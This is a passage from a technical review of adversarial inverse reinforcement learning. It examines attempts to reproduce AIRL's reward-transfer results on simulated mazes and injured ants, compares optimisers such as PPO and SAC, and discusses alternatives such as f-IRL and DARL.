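Fu and colleagues call the difference between AIRL and GAIL negligible, which is fair for the state-action version of AIRL. GAIL is 120 points ahead on the ant, and AIRL is 197 ahead on the half-cheetah. But the state-only version, the one that transfers, trails GAIL on every task except the pendulum.

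The random score on the half-cheetah is probably missing a minus sign. The other three random scores are negative, and the standard half-cheetah task rewards running forwards and penalises torque, so random actions should not earn nearly 1,000 points. If the random policy scored −988.4, state-only AIRL closed 67% of the gap between the random and expert scores, but if the printed 988.4 is right, it did worse than random.

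Later results suggest that the half-cheetah penalty came from the set-up. In the imitation runs of Luo and colleagues, where g was a neural network instead of a linear function, state-only AIRL scored 4,245 on the half-cheetah and GAIL scored 4,252. The state-only restriction hurt on the walker, where AIRL scored 2,150 and GAIL 3,361. Ni and colleagues reimplemented AIRL with a different policy optimiser and a state-only reward, and found that it imitated poorly even after extensive tuning.

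A copied GAIL policy is usually the better choice when the dynamics don't change, but it is useless after the ant loses two legs. Fu and colleagues tested no changes in between, where either method could do better. When Luo and colleagues varied joint damping as well as gravity, the copied policy did much better on the ant than their own transferable reward.

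## Have other groups reproduced the transfer results?

Other groups have reproduced the transfer results only in part. Qureshi and colleagues reran both tests in 2018 with an adaptation of the original code and came close to the published results. State-only AIRL solved the changed maze, and on the disabled ant it reached 41% of the oracle's score, the same share Fu and colleagues had reported. Groups that rebuilt AIRL around a different learning algorithm had less success. *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reported erratic results on the maze and failure on the ant. Ni and colleagues (2020) and Hoshino, Ota and colleagues (2021), in *OPIRL*, could not get AIRL to walk even on a healthy ant, so they had little of use to transfer. *oIRL* (2020), by Venuto, Precup and colleagues, also reports AIRL scores on altered ants, but those scores are for copied policies.

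A low transfer score counts against AIRL's reward only if AIRL had first learned to imitate the expert in the source environment. If the imitation failed, the reward was probably poor before the transfer, and the score is weak evidence about Fu and colleagues' claim. Judging a rerun therefore requires the healthy ant's results as well as the disabled ant's.

Studies also use different optimisers. Fu and colleagues used trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which improves a policy using only steps that the current policy has just taken. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is closely related. Soft actor-critic (SAC) stores old steps in a replay buffer and learns from them many times, so it usually needs far fewer steps in the environment.

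In the table, "true reward" is the score of an agent trained on the true reward in the same environment. The AIRL scores are for state-only rewards, except perhaps in the rows from Hoshino and colleagues and *oIRL*.

| Study | Test | Optimiser | Runs | AIRL | True reward | Where AIRL's score comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qureshi and colleagues | Maze | TRPO or PPO | 5 | −8.07 ± 0.50 | −4.98 | Rerun |
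| Qureshi and colleagues | Ant, front legs disabled | TRPO or PPO | 5 | 175.5 ± 27.3 | 432.7 | Rerun |
| *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* | Maze | SAC | 10 | Solved, high variance (curves only) | −7.33 | Rerun of a modified AIRL |
| *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* | Ant, front legs disabled | SAC | 10 | Failed (curves only) | 1,089 | Rerun of a modified AIRL |
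| Ni and colleagues | Ant, front legs disabled | TRPO | 5 | 130.3 | 315.5 | Copied from Fu and colleagues |
| Ni and colleagues | Healthy ant, imitation only | SAC | 3 | −54.7 ± 28.5 | 5,926 | Rerun |
| *oIRL* | Ant, all legs doubled | PPO for the true reward | 100 | −11.6 | 142.9 | Rerun, but with a copied policy |
| *oIRL* | Ant, one leg shortened | PPO for the true reward | 100 | 134.3 | 335.4 | Rerun, but with a copied policy |
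| Hoshino and colleagues | Maze | SAC for the expert | 5 | −44.4 ± 12.0 | −8.4 | Rerun |
| Hoshino and colleagues | Ant, all legs doubled | SAC for the expert | 5 | −42.8 ± 32.3 | 5,419.4 | Rerun |
| Hoshino and colleagues | Ant, two legs shortened | SAC for the expert | 5 | −9.1 ± 33.0 | 729.9 | Rerun |

AIRL's score can be compared with the true-reward score in the same row, but not with scores from other papers. Two of the papers double the length of all the ant's legs, yet an agent trained on the true reward scores 142.9 in one and 5,419.4 in the other. Even on the ant that Fu and colleagues designed, such agents have scored from 315.5 to 1,089. True-reward scores vary less in the maze, from about −5 to −8.5.

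Each of these papers also proposes its own method and uses AIRL as the baseline or starting point. A poorly tuned baseline would not weaken a paper's case for the new method, although Ni and colleagues say they tuned theirs at length.

### A close match with the original code

Qureshi and colleagues repeated the most informative comparison in the original paper. They used AIRL to learn a state-only reward and a state-action reward on the ordinary ant and the ordinary maze, then trained new agents with each reward after the ant was disabled and the maze was shifted. Agents trained with the state-action reward scored 46.1 on the disabled ant and −19.28 in the shifted maze, well behind those trained with the state-only reward in both tests.

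They also report standard deviations, which Fu and colleagues left out. The state-only version leads by 129 points on the ant, with a standard error of about 14, and by 11.2 points in the maze, with a standard error of about 0.9. If the five trials were independent, chance is not a plausible explanation for either lead.

The spread also suggests that the ant's mean doesn't hide a mixture of good runs and failures. If two of Qureshi and colleagues' five agents had matched the expert's 432.7 and the other three had scored zero, the mean would have been 173, almost exactly what they found, but the standard deviation would have been above 200 instead of 27. Their agents all fell short by a similar amount, so the shortfall is systematic, at least in their rerun. Qureshi and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the missing torque penalty, and they report that agents trained on the state-only reward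 moved aggressively and sometimes flipped over.

Their reward function was a two-layer neural network with 32 units per layer. Unlike Fu and colleagues' linear function, it could have stored much of the old route around the wall, but the agent still found the new one. The linear form therefore can't be the only thing that keeps the route out of the reward.

The rerun agrees less well with the original on the tasks without transfer. On the healthy ant, the policy trained alongside the state-only reward reached 271.3, or 29% of the expert's 935.1. On the half-cheetah it reached 121.1, or 6% of the expert's 2,139.8. In Fu and colleagues' benchmark, the shares were 71% and 49%. Qureshi and colleagues conclude that state-only AIRL fails to recover a policy in these tasks. They gave each method 20 demonstrations, while Fu and colleagues gave 50, which may or may not explain the difference.

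The new agent on the injured ant got closer to its expert (41%) than the imitating policy on the healthy ant got to its own (29%). The imitating policy learned while the classifier was still changing, whereas the new agent trained from scratch on the finished reward. A reward can evidently be more useful than the policy trained alongside it, so poor imitation is a warning about the reward but doesn't prove that the reward is bad.

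Qureshi and colleagues adapted the original program, so their result shows that the published scores were not due to luck. It is weaker evidence that the method would work in an independent implementation, because a quirk of the original code or its simulated ant would carry over to the rerun.

### The maze in other hands

*Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Samin Arnob, replaces TRPO with SAC and uses the original maze and ant environments. Arnob kept AIRL's discriminator but trained the policy directly on g, the state-only part of the reward, without the shaping term. In theory, this should lead to the same final policy, since SAC supplies its own entropy bonus. But g alone gave much better imitation than the three other combinations Arnob tried, although he compared them on only one task with one random seed.

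Arnob did not tune the settings for each environment, and he says that doing so might reduce the variance in the maze.

Unlike Fu and colleagues, he apparently did not train the new agent from scratch. He describes retraining a policy that had already learned the source task, and notes that such a policy explores little. To compensate, he ran an expert agent for a random number of steps, up to 100, and let the learner start from there. Scores rose and variance fell. He also tried a policy made of several small networks, with a "gating" network to set the weight of each. With eight small networks, the variance was lower than with plain SAC. Retraining only the gating network was not enough to solve the changed maze, so the old movements could not simply be recombined into the new route.

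This counts as a partial reproduction. The learned reward contained enough information for an agent to learn the new route, but agents learned it reliably only with help that the original experiment did not use.

Two other reruns of the maze went worse. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* reports −22.7, which is closer to the score of the original paper's copied GAIL policy than to that of a solved maze. Hoshino and colleagues got −44.4 by training on the AIRL reward in the new maze. They got better scores, −32.1 and −36.0, by copying over two unchanged policies from imitation methods that learn no reusable reward.

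Hoshino and colleagues suggest that AIRL may have scored poorly because it had too few steps in the environment or failed to recover a good reward in the source maze. A third possible reason is that the reward in their formula for AIRL's discriminator depends on the action as well as the state. If they ran AIRL in that form, the poor score would agree with the original paper, because Fu and colleagues had already found that this version fails.

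### A healthy ant that walked and an injured one that did not

The clearest negative result also comes from Arnob. His version of AIRL learned to move like the expert on the intact ant, but on the injured ant the agent failed to relearn walking from the same reward, with either plain SAC or the composite policy. Failed imitation therefore cannot explain the failed transfer.

The injury was the same as in the original experiment, and Arnob describes how the code implements it. Each simulated joint has a gear ratio that converts the agent's command into torque. Fu and colleagues set it to 1 for the disabled joints and 150 for the others, so a disabled joint produces 1/150 of the normal torque for the same command. The code also shrinks the two disabled legs and, according to Arnob, enlarges the other two.

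Arnob does not conclude that transfer is impossible with his method. He suggests that the leg sizes may have favoured Fu and colleagues, since a body that suits a task makes it easier to learn. But he used the same body, so this would explain the difference only if the body suited their TRPO agent better than his SAC agent, and his other measurements give no sign of that. When he trained SAC on the true reward of the injured ant, it averaged 1,089 over ten seeds after a million steps.

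That number shows that SAC can find a good gait on this body when the reward is right, so the failure must come from the learned reward or the agent's starting point. If the agent did begin with its old policy, it first had to unlearn a four-legged gait, unlike the SAC agents trained on the true reward. Training a freshly initialised agent on the same learned reward would separate the two explanations.

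The 1,089 also strengthens the suspicion that a disabled ant can score higher than the original oracle's 315.5. AIRL's 130.3 is 41% of 315.5 but would be 12% of 1,089. The 315.5 and the 1,089 come from different programs, and differences in episode length or simulator version could account for part of the gap. Still, if TRPO stopped early on the true reward, it probably stopped early on the learned one as well, so both the 130.3 and the 315.5 may reflect TRPO's limits more than the quality of the rewards.

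### When AIRL cannot imitate in the first place

Ni and colleagues rebuilt AIRL on SAC to compare it fairly with their own method, f-IRL. They tested AIRL on four simulated bodies with one, four and sixteen demonstrations. On the healthy ant, AIRL's return as a fraction of the expert's was 0.00 in all three cases.

The zeros overstate AIRL's performance, because Ni and colleagues replaced negative shares with zero. The returns on the ant were −54.7, −14.2 and −49.7, while the expert scored about 5,900. The agents did much worse than a stock ant that stands still. AIRL reached about 1% of the expert's return on the hopper and less than that on the two-legged walker. Ni and colleagues changed the learning rates and the size of the replay buffer for each body and found that AIRL still worked only on the half-cheetah, "even after tremendous tuning".

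AIRL reached only 19% of the expert's return on the half-cheetah. Ni and colleagues then trained a new agent from scratch on AIRL's learned reward, and it scored −3% of the expert's return even though the body and dynamics were unchanged. On the same test, f-IRL reached 102% and maximum-entropy IRL 96%.

Hoshino and colleagues found much the same a year later. On the healthy ant, AIRL scored −44.0 with one demonstration, 56.9 with four and 21.7 with sixteen, while the expert scored 4,875. They attribute the low scores to their limit of one million environment steps, which is small for a method designed to learn only from fresh experience. On the half-cheetah, AIRL scored highest with one demonstration (1,990.8) and fell to 1,356.8 with sixteen, so a lack of expert data was not the problem.

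Hoshino and colleagues' results on the altered ants cannot count as evidence against reward transfer, because their imitator had already failed on the source task, with a score near zero. An agent trained on that imitator's reward scored −9.1 on the ant with shortened legs, and there was no reason to expect better. The same applies to the ant with doubled legs.

AIRL can imitate an expert. In Luo and colleagues' runs, state-only AIRL imitated the half-cheetah expert as well as GAIL did. Zhang and colleagues, who cite both Arnob and Hoshino, later got an AIRL variant to transfer to two altered ants. The failures of 2020 and 2021 came from particular implementations, but they show how easily a competent group can fail to get AIRL running.

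### Scores that look like reruns

Ni and colleagues also print a table for the injured ant, which sets five scores side by side:

- −29.9 for a copied GAIL policy,
- 130.3 for AIRL,
- 145.5 for maximum-entropy IRL,
- 141.1 for f-IRL,
- 315.5 for an agent trained on the true reward.

Ni and colleagues ran AIRL on this test, could not match the published performance, and took the scores for AIRL and GAIL from Fu and colleagues instead. They explain this in an appendix, and the main text alone gives the impression of a single experiment. The 130.3 is therefore Fu and colleagues' original result. The failed rerun is the new evidence, but Ni and colleagues do not give its score.

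The GAIL score given for the ant is also wrong. It is −29.9, which Fu and colleagues report for the copied policy in the maze. Their score for the ant is −58.8. The error does not affect the ranking, because the copied policy comes last either way.

The 315.5 equals the original oracle's score to the decimal place, so Ni and colleagues almost certainly copied it too, although the appendix does not mention it. This matters more than the GAIL slip because they trained their own agents with SAC, while the 315.5 comes from TRPO. f-IRL's 141.1 is 45% of that oracle score, but it would have been only 13% if they had trained SAC on the true reward and obtained something near Arnob's 1,089.

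In a later table, f-IRL's score rises to 232.5 and the other four scores are unchanged. The new score is from the best single seed with up to 50 demonstrations, whereas AIRL's 130.3 is a mean over five runs. Ni and colleagues describe the result as a large margin over the baselines. A best run will usually beat a mean even when the two methods are equally good, so the margin is weak evidence that f-IRL is better.

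*oIRL* does run AIRL, but it does not test reward transfer. The paper extends AIRL with "options", which are sub-policies that an agent can switch between, and says it aims to learn rewards that do not depend on the dynamics. Its experiments train each method on the ordinary ant and then run the trained *policy* unchanged on the altered ants, as Fu and colleagues did with GAIL.

AIRL's copied policy scored 134.3 on the ant with one shortened leg, 40% of the 335.4 that PPO reached on the true reward. The copied GAIL policy in the original paper scored below zero, but that ant had lost the use of two legs. A copied policy may keep working after a mild injury, but the copied policies did poorly when the whole body changed. On the ant with doubled legs, AIRL's policy scored −11.6 and the two versions of oIRL scored 4.7 and −1.7, while the true reward gave 142.9.

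The same applies to the mazes in that paper, which are grids with a row of lava and a gap to cross. After the gap moved from the middle to the right, AIRL's copied policy scored 0.64 on a scale where the true reward gave 1.00. It scored 0.11 in a second maze with a moved barrier.

AIRL's score on an injured ant is 41% of the oracle's in Fu and colleagues' paper, Qureshi and colleagues' and Ni and colleagues', and 40% in *oIRL*. These are not four independent measurements of the same effect, because Ni and colleagues copied their figure from Fu and colleagues, and the *oIRL* figure involves no learned reward.

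### Other state-only rewards on the injured ant

Ni and colleagues' own two scores are for methods other than AIRL, but they help show whether a state-only reward still works once the ant is injured. f-IRL adjusts a reward on states until an agent trained on it visits each state as often as the expert does. It needs no shaping term, because it trains the policy on the state-only reward throughout. In their experiments, maximum-entropy IRL also used a state-only reward. With both methods, new agents learned to move the injured ant forward.

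Their pictures show the ant resting on its two disabled legs and crawling, a gait like the one in the original paper and one that no demonstration contained. Qureshi and colleagues also show that the injured ant has to turn its body before moving sideways, which the healthy ant does not. Two groups besides Fu and colleagues have therefore seen a learned reward produce a new way of walking, which is less likely to happen by accident than a positive score.

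The numbers are less reliable. Ni and colleagues give no spread for either method, and their appendix describes the demonstrations inconsistently, with 16 trajectories in one place and 32 in another. The gap between 145.5 and 141.1 therefore doesn't show that either method is better.

Hoshino and colleagues independently tested f-IRL. It scored 3,230 on the healthy ant, about two thirds of the expert's score, which was high enough to make a transfer test meaningful. On the ant with two shortened front legs, new agents trained on f-IRL's reward scored 463.1 ± 113.6, or 63% of the score of agents trained on the true reward. Agents trained on AIRL's reward scored below zero. On the ant with doubled legs, agents trained on f-IRL's reward scored 554.4 ± 317.0, about 10% of the true-reward score.

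In the maze, f-IRL scored −120.0 ± 31.0, by far the worst result in Hoshino and colleagues' table, against −44.4 for AIRL. The theorem that Ni and colleagues take from Fu and colleagues covers both methods, and the maze is supposed to be the easier test. A method's success on the ant evidently does not guarantee success in the maze.

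## Which training choices decide whether the reward transfers?

In the experiments so far, the choice of optimiser in the source environment made the clearest difference. Zhang and colleagues trained AIRL with two optimisers, and only one produced rewards that transferred, although the other was better at imitation. The reward also depends on how much of the learner's past behaviour the discriminator is trained on, how long training lasts, how large the reward network is and whether an episode can end early. Few studies change one of these at a time, so there is much less evidence about why a given setting works than that it works.

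### The original settings

Fu and colleagues used a grid search to choose the linear g and two-layer h, with an entropy weight of 1.0 for the maze and 0.1 for the ant. On the ant, TRPO updated the policy every 10,000 environment steps.

The entropy weight also sets the scale of the learned reward. For a soft-optimal expert with weight α, AIRL's f converges to the advantage divided by α. If the ant's expert used a weight of 0.1, a perfectly learned g would be ten times the true reward, plus a constant. A new agent would then need a weight of 1 to behave like the expert. With a weight of 0.1, it would behave as if it had the true reward and a weight of 0.01, so it would explore much less. The paper does not specify whether its listed weights also applied to the expert. It also does not specify whether they replace the entropy bonus already in AIRL's signal, f − log π, or add to it.

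The learner's samples from the latest 20 rounds help preserve the reward's earlier signals. On the ant, these samples cover 200,000 steps, which would be 2% of a 10-million-step run.

Old samples can also cause an error, because AIRL's formula for D contains the action probability of one policy, while the stored samples come from twenty. In the state where the expert chooses action a 80% of the time, suppose the learner has just moved from 20% to 80% and half of the stored samples are from before the move. Action a then appears in half of the stored samples for that state. If the formula uses the current policy's probabilities, the best f puts a ahead of b by 2.77 instead of the correct 1.39. The error disappears once the learner has stopped changing for 20 rounds. If the buffer held the whole run, the error would never quite disappear unless the formula used the average probability over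 all the stored policies.

### Training a new agent on the finished reward

Forgetting matters because a new agent starts out clumsy, and Luo and colleagues found that GAIL discriminators from late in training were unreliable on clumsy behaviour. A likely reason is that once the learner stops falling over, the discriminator no longer trains on examples of falling, so the low score it gave them can drift as its weights keep changing.

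Ni and colleagues argue that this is a general fault of adversarial imitation. These methods improve the policy by a single step after each classifier update, so the policy learns from a sequence of rewards, none of which has to be able to train a policy from scratch. Their own method, f-IRL, trains the policy on the current reward between reward updates, as does maximum-entropy IRL. New agents trained on the finished rewards from either method reached 93% of the expert's return on the hopper and about 80% on the healthy ant. AIRL's reward failed the same test on the half-cheetah, the only body on which they could run it.

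Sapora, Swamy and colleagues (2024) describe the same trade-off in *EvIL*. Classical IRL tests every reward by training a policy on it to completion, a guarantee that GAIL and AIRL give up to save computation. To see how much this matters, they trained imitators on 100 expert trajectories per body, then trained new agents from scratch on the final reward in the *same* environment. On the ant, the new agent's return was negative. On the hopper, the walker and a humanoid, it stopped improving well below the expert's return.

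The base method is a variant of GAIL whose discriminator takes only states as input. It has no log π and no separate shaping term, so the result isn't a direct test of AIRL. But it shows that a state-only input doesn't prevent this failure, which occurred without any change in dynamics.

Sapora and colleagues propose three remedies:

- The discriminator trains on everything the learner has ever done, instead of on recent behaviour.
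- Five discriminators train against five separate learners, and the reward is their average.
- The learners occasionally restart from random weights, often at first and less often later, so the discriminators keep meeting beginners.

They measured how well the learned reward correlated with the true one, on the states that the learner visited at the end of training.

| Version | One learner | Five learners |
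|---|---|---|
| Base method | −0.02 | 0.14 |
| Base method + full buffer | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| Base method + restarts | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| All remedies | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| All remedies, no buffer | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| All remedies, no restarts | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| All remedies, larger reward network | 0.26 | 0.51 |

Restarts mattered most. With five learners, restarts alone scored within 0.04 of the full method, while removing them lowered the score by 0.42. The buffer, the remedy closest to Fu and colleagues' 20-round window, helped less. Standard errors are about 0.1 in most single-learner rows and much smaller with five learners.

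The last row is relevant to the choice of a linear g. Increasing the hidden layers from 128 to 512 units lowered the correlation, so a more flexible reward did worse here. Penalising large weights or outputs also limits the reward's flexibility, and removing the L2 penalty lowered the five-learner correlation from 0.67 to 0.61. But a reward doesn't have to be linear to transfer, since Qureshi and colleagues reproduced the published ant result with a small network.

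With these remedies, new agents did much better, although the walker and the ant still learned slowly. Sapora and colleagues then tried to speed up retraining by adding a shaping term based on the expert's value function, which AIRL's h is supposed to learn. They used the value estimate from the expert's own training as the potential. The shaping term helped on the ant but hindered learning on the hopper, the walker and the humanoid, perhaps because such an estimate is accurate only in states that a good policy visits. This is another practical reason to discard h.

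An alternative is to search for a potential directly. An evolution strategy tries random variations of the potential, trains a new agent with each, and moves towards the variations whose agents learned fastest. With 300 generations of 64 candidates, the search takes 19,200 shortened training runs, so it is practical only in a fast simulator. The resulting rewards trained new agents faster than the unshaped ones, both when the environment replaced 5% of actions with random ones and when the bodies had different limb lengths and joint ranges. Unshaped rewards with the three remedies also beat a cloned policy in both tests.

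### PPO in the source, SAC in the target

In both of their 2024 papers, Zhang and colleagues vary the optimiser in each environment separately. They learned a reward with AIRL using either PPO or SAC, and then trained a new agent on it with either PPO or SAC. They ran the four combinations on five pairs of environments:

1. from a maze with the opening on one side to the mirror-image maze;
2. from the same source maze to a more complicated one;
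3. from a maze with two barriers to the same complicated target;
4. from the healthy ant to the ant with two disabled legs;
5. from the healthy ant to an ant with legs twice as long.

On all five pairs, PPO in the source followed by SAC in the target came close to the oracle, an agent trained with SAC on the true reward. PPO in both places also did well on the first pair but fell behind on the others. Both combinations with SAC in the source did poorly. The reward for the complicated maze worked about equally well whichever of the two source mazes it came from.

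This is the best transfer result for AIRL since the original, and on the disabled ant it looks better, since Fu and colleagues reached 41% of a weaker oracle's performance. The papers give only curves, so the gap to the oracle has to be estimated from a plot. The five random seeds are for the target environment, and the papers do not report how many times AIRL learned the reward. The spread may therefore show how reliably an agent learns from a good reward rather than how reliably AIRL finds one.

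Training length mattered too. Zhang and colleagues regarded the maze reward as learned after 4 million steps, but the ant's reward was still changing then and needed 9 million. They took six versions of the reward from the last million steps of each run (from 9.145 to 10 million on the ant) and trained new agents on each, and all of them worked. The result therefore did not depend on a lucky stopping point within the last tenth of the run, though successive versions from one run are similar to each other. Hoshino and colleagues, whose AIRL agents never learned to walk, had stopped at one million steps.

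The amount of data may also explain why Zhang and colleagues' results conflict with those of Ni and colleagues, who found that AIRL with SAC reached about 1% of the expert's return on the hopper. With the same optimiser, Zhang and colleagues got close to the expert on the hopper, the walker, the swimmer and the half-cheetah, and learned faster than with PPO. Their expert data came from a buffer of a million steps, while Ni and colleagues used at most 16 trajectories. They also made several policy updates for each discriminator update, which keeps the discriminator from overfitting to a policy that has hardly changed. Neither study tested which difference caused the gap in results. In the transfer experiments, Zhang and colleagues also tried buffers of 10,000 steps, and report that their combination still worked.

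The standard recipe transfers g alone, but the algorithm that Zhang and colleagues print passes log D − log(1 − D), which equals f − log π, to SAC in the target. If π is still the source policy, the new agent earns a bonus for every action that the old policy rarely took. In the three-state world, this happens to help. After the swap, the signal is −1.8 for a and +1.8 for b, so the agent picks b 97% of the time. But if nothing had changed, the signal would be zero for both actions, and the agent would choose at random. If π is instead the new agent's own policy, −log π is just an extra entropy bonus. Anyone repeating the experiment would first have to determine which policy π refers to, because the two readings give different rewards.

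### Entropy or variance?

Unlike PPO, SAC adds an entropy bonus to the reward and learns from old steps in a replay buffer. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* attributes the poor transfer to the entropy bonus, while *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* attributes it to the use of old steps.

The entropy argument compares two Bellman equations. The expert maximises ordinary reward, so its Q-function satisfies the ordinary equation. The learner uses SAC, so its Q-function satisfies the soft one, which contains the entropy of the next action. Assuming that the two Q-functions differ only by a function u of the state, Zhang and colleagues subtract one equation from the other and get

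r′(s) = r(s) + γE[u(s′)] − u(s) + γαE[log π(a′ | s′)].

The first three terms are the familiar reward shaping. The last term penalizes states that lead to states where the expert's action is uncertain, so it depends on the expert's policy and hence on the source dynamics. They argue that with PPO both equations take their ordinary form and the last term disappears.

The premise almost never holds. With a finite set of actions, a soft-optimal learner gives every action some probability, while an ordinary optimal expert takes only the best ones. The two policies can be equal only if all actions in every state are equally good. Zhang and colleagues contrast their result with Fu and colleagues' Theorem 5.1, which they say relies on the ordinary Bellman equation. But the proof in Fu and colleagues' appendix uses the soft equation for both reward functions, so the entropy terms cancel.

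PPO does not remove entropy from AIRL, because the signal f − log π already contains an entropy bonus. SAC adds a second bonus, and this double counting causes a different distortion from the theorem's. In the three-state world, with an extra entropy weight of 1, the learner ends up choosing action a 76% of the time instead of the expert's 86%. The discriminator keeps correcting for the mismatch, and the learned reward puts A 2.6 points above B instead of 2. A new agent would still behave correctly after the swap, choosing action b 91% of the time, so an error of this size and direction would not explain a complete failure to transfer.

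Zhang and colleagues base their variance argument on the fact that old steps come from an older policy π_b, so they write the Q-function update with a correction factor π(a | s)/π_b(a | s). The factor is always 1 when the agent learns only from its current policy. When the agent learns from old steps, the factor varies, which makes the updates vary more. They argue that this instability disrupts reward recovery.

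SAC does not use that factor, though. It learns the value of the action taken in the stored step, then samples the *next* action from the current policy, so the data need no correction for which policy collected them. The derivation also uses a variance formula for products of independent quantities, but both factors here depend on the same action. Replaying old steps can destabilise learning for other reasons, especially while the reward keeps changing, but this calculation doesn't establish that.

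Results from other papers count against both accounts in their simple form. Fu and colleagues used an entropy weight of 1.0 in the maze, and their reward transferred. f-IRL uses SAC, with its entropy bonus and replay buffer, and Ni and colleagues could train new agents on its rewards. So neither property of SAC is enough by itself to ruin a reward, though either could do so in combination with AIRL's discriminator.

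Zhang and colleagues' experiments can't separate the effect of replaying old steps from that of the entropy bonus, since replacing PPO with SAC changes both. An optimiser that replays old steps without an entropy bonus would help, and *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* includes one, TD3. But AIRL with TD3 varied greatly between ten seeds even when imitating in the source maze. The paper attributes this to a deterministic policy that explores too little to give the discriminator a useful gradient, and doesn't pursue TD3 further. It also doesn't test PPO with an added entropy bonus as large as SAC's, which would help separate the two effects.

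A third possibility follows from the retraining experiments. PPO learns slowly, so its discriminator trains on millions of steps of mediocre behaviour. SAC improves quickly, so its discriminator may train almost entirely on near-expert behaviour, and the reward would then stop being useful to a beginner. Adding restarts to AIRL with SAC would test this. If the reward then transferred, the lack of beginner behaviour would be the more likely cause.

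### When an episode can end early

The sign of the reward matters when the agent can end an episode, for instance by falling over. GAIL can use its classifier's output D to compute the reward −log(1 − D), which is always positive. At D = 1/2 this gives 0.69 per step, so an agent gets more reward by surviving, whatever else it does. The alternative, log D, is always negative and encourages the agent to end the episode early. AIRL's log D − log(1 − D) can take either sign, which avoids a built-in bias toward longer or shorter episodes.

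A subtler bias remains at convergence. If f equals log π_E, the average of f − log π over the learner's own actions is minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the learner's policy and the expert's, which is zero for a perfect copy and negative for any other policy. A new learner trained on the finished f therefore gets negative reward on average at each step, but zero after the episode ends, so it can score higher by falling over at once than by staying up and walking badly.

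This would fit a pattern in the failed reruns. When Ni and colleagues ran AIRL, it made progress only on the half-cheetah, which, unlike the hopper, walker and ant, cannot end an episode by falling in the standard simulator. No one has tested the connection, and Luo and colleagues did get state-only AIRL to imitate reasonably well on the walker.

Transferring g alone removes the shaping but does not determine the constant in g, so the sign of the reward is also undetermined. One can choose the constant, for example to make the expert's average reward per step clearly positive, but this assumes that the expert wanted the episode to continue.

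### Choosing settings without the true reward

A researcher with a simulator can score every setting on the true reward and keep the best, but someone who needs IRL doesn't have the true reward. Hussenot and colleagues tested stand-ins for it in *Hyperparameter Selection for Imitation Learning* (2021), such as how closely the learner's behaviour resembles the demonstrations. They found that these are often good enough to pick workable settings for imitation.

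Transfer is harder, because a policy can imitate well even when the learned reward is bad. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, SAC imitated faster and better than PPO on the four bodies where they compared them, but its rewards transferred worse on the mazes and the ants. Choosing the source optimiser by imitation score would therefore have meant choosing the wrong one for transfer. They nevertheless argue that a good policy guarantees a good reward, since no bad reward could produce it. That would be true if the policy had trained only on the final reward, but in AIRL it has also trained on all the earlier ones.

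*What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (Orsini et al., 2021) varied more than 50 design choices, including the form of the reward, ways to regularise the discriminator, and AIRL's two additions to GAIL's classifier, the shaping term and the subtraction of log π. The study scored the imitating policies but did not train new agents in changed environments. The settings that scored best are a sensible starting point for getting AIRL to imitate at all, which several groups failed to do, but the ranking could differ for transfer.

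A better test, which needs no true reward, is to train a new agent from scratch on g in the source environment and check whether its behaviour matches the demonstrations. The base method of Sapora and colleagues would have failed this test on all four bodies, as AIRL did on Ni and colleagues' half-cheetah. The test requires one more training run per setting, and a reward that encodes the source dynamics can still pass it. The state-only form of g is meant to exclude such rewards, and repeating the test under slightly altered dynamics, such as heavier limbs or occasional random actions, would catch some of those that remain.

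## Which alternatives to a state-only reward have been tried?

A state-only reward can't penalize an agent for how it reaches a state. Suppose a van can reach the next town in the same time in a low gear or a high one, but the high gear burns 2 more units of fuel. A soft-optimal driver with α = 1 picks the low gear 88% of the time. Both gears lead to the same state, so an agent trained on any state-only reward picks each gear half the time. Adding the fuel level to the state would solve the problem, but only if the demonstrations recorded it.

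Torque costs on simulated robots raise the same difficulty, which may explain part of state-only AIRL's loss of performance on the half-cheetah. Letting g depend on the action isn't enough to fix this, because g can then absorb the source environment's dynamics, as it did in the maze and ant experiments. A reward that depends on actions needs some other way to keep those dynamics out.

### Hiding the next state from the classifier

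Luo and colleagues' method, dynamics-agnostic discriminator-ensemble reward learning (DARL), starts from the fact that a shaped reward on states and actions contains the term Φ(T(s, a)). A classifier whose only inputs are s and a can learn such a reward only by internally predicting the state the action leads to. DARL tries to remove the information needed for that prediction.

One small network compresses the state into 64 numbers and another compresses the action into 16. The classifier works like GAIL's, except that its only input is these 80 numbers, called z. Another network learns to predict the next state, s′, from z. Training adjusts the two compressing networks to help the classifier, but penalizes them when z predicts the true next state better than one shuffled in from another transition. This penalty, weighted by η, estimates an upper bound on the mutual information between z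 and s′, which measures how much knowing one reveals about the other.

In the three-state world, the penalty would let the classifier keep the difference between A and B, which the true reward depends on, because both lead to S and telling them apart gives no information about the next state. It would discourage the harmful table of action rewards, because telling a from b in S reveals the next state completely.

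The penalty suits a running ant less well. The ant's current speed, which earns the reward, is an excellent predictor of its speed a twentieth of a second later, so the penalty also discourages the reward from using speed. Torque is an intermediate case. It determines how the body moves, but the cost depends on its squared size, which reveals less about the next state than the torque itself. The theorem in the DARL paper concerns the bound on mutual information and doesn't show that a reward with little information about s′ is correct.

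The evidence is therefore experimental. In the tests with varying gravity where GAIL's discriminator had failed, DARL's reward agreed with the true reward 91% to 94% of the time about whether a training update had helped, against 61% at best for AIRL. New agents trained on DARL's reward came close to the oracle and sometimes learned faster, although the paper gives their returns only as curves. New agents trained on either version of AIRL's reward failed to learn.

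The deterministic expert may explain some of AIRL's failure. DARL also uses the always-positive reward −log(1 − D), which favours staying upright. But GAIL failed with a reward of the same form, so the reward's sign can't be the whole explanation.

The most important setting is η, the size of the penalty. On the half-cheetah, the reward failed to transfer without the penalty, but too large a penalty removed useful information. Luo and colleagues used 0.0003 on the hopper and walker, 0.01 on the half-cheetah and 1 on the ant, so the largest value was more than 3,000 times the smallest. On the unchanged hopper, the reward worked better without the penalty. Someone without the true reward would struggle to choose η, because a good result in the source environment doesn't show that the reward will transfer.

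DARL did worse than the copied policy on the ant when joint damping also varied. Luo and colleagues suspect this is because the ant's large state and action spaces make it hard for the encoders to remove the dynamics. All these results come from their own experiments. DARL is attractive because it needs only eight demonstrations per body and practice in the source environment.

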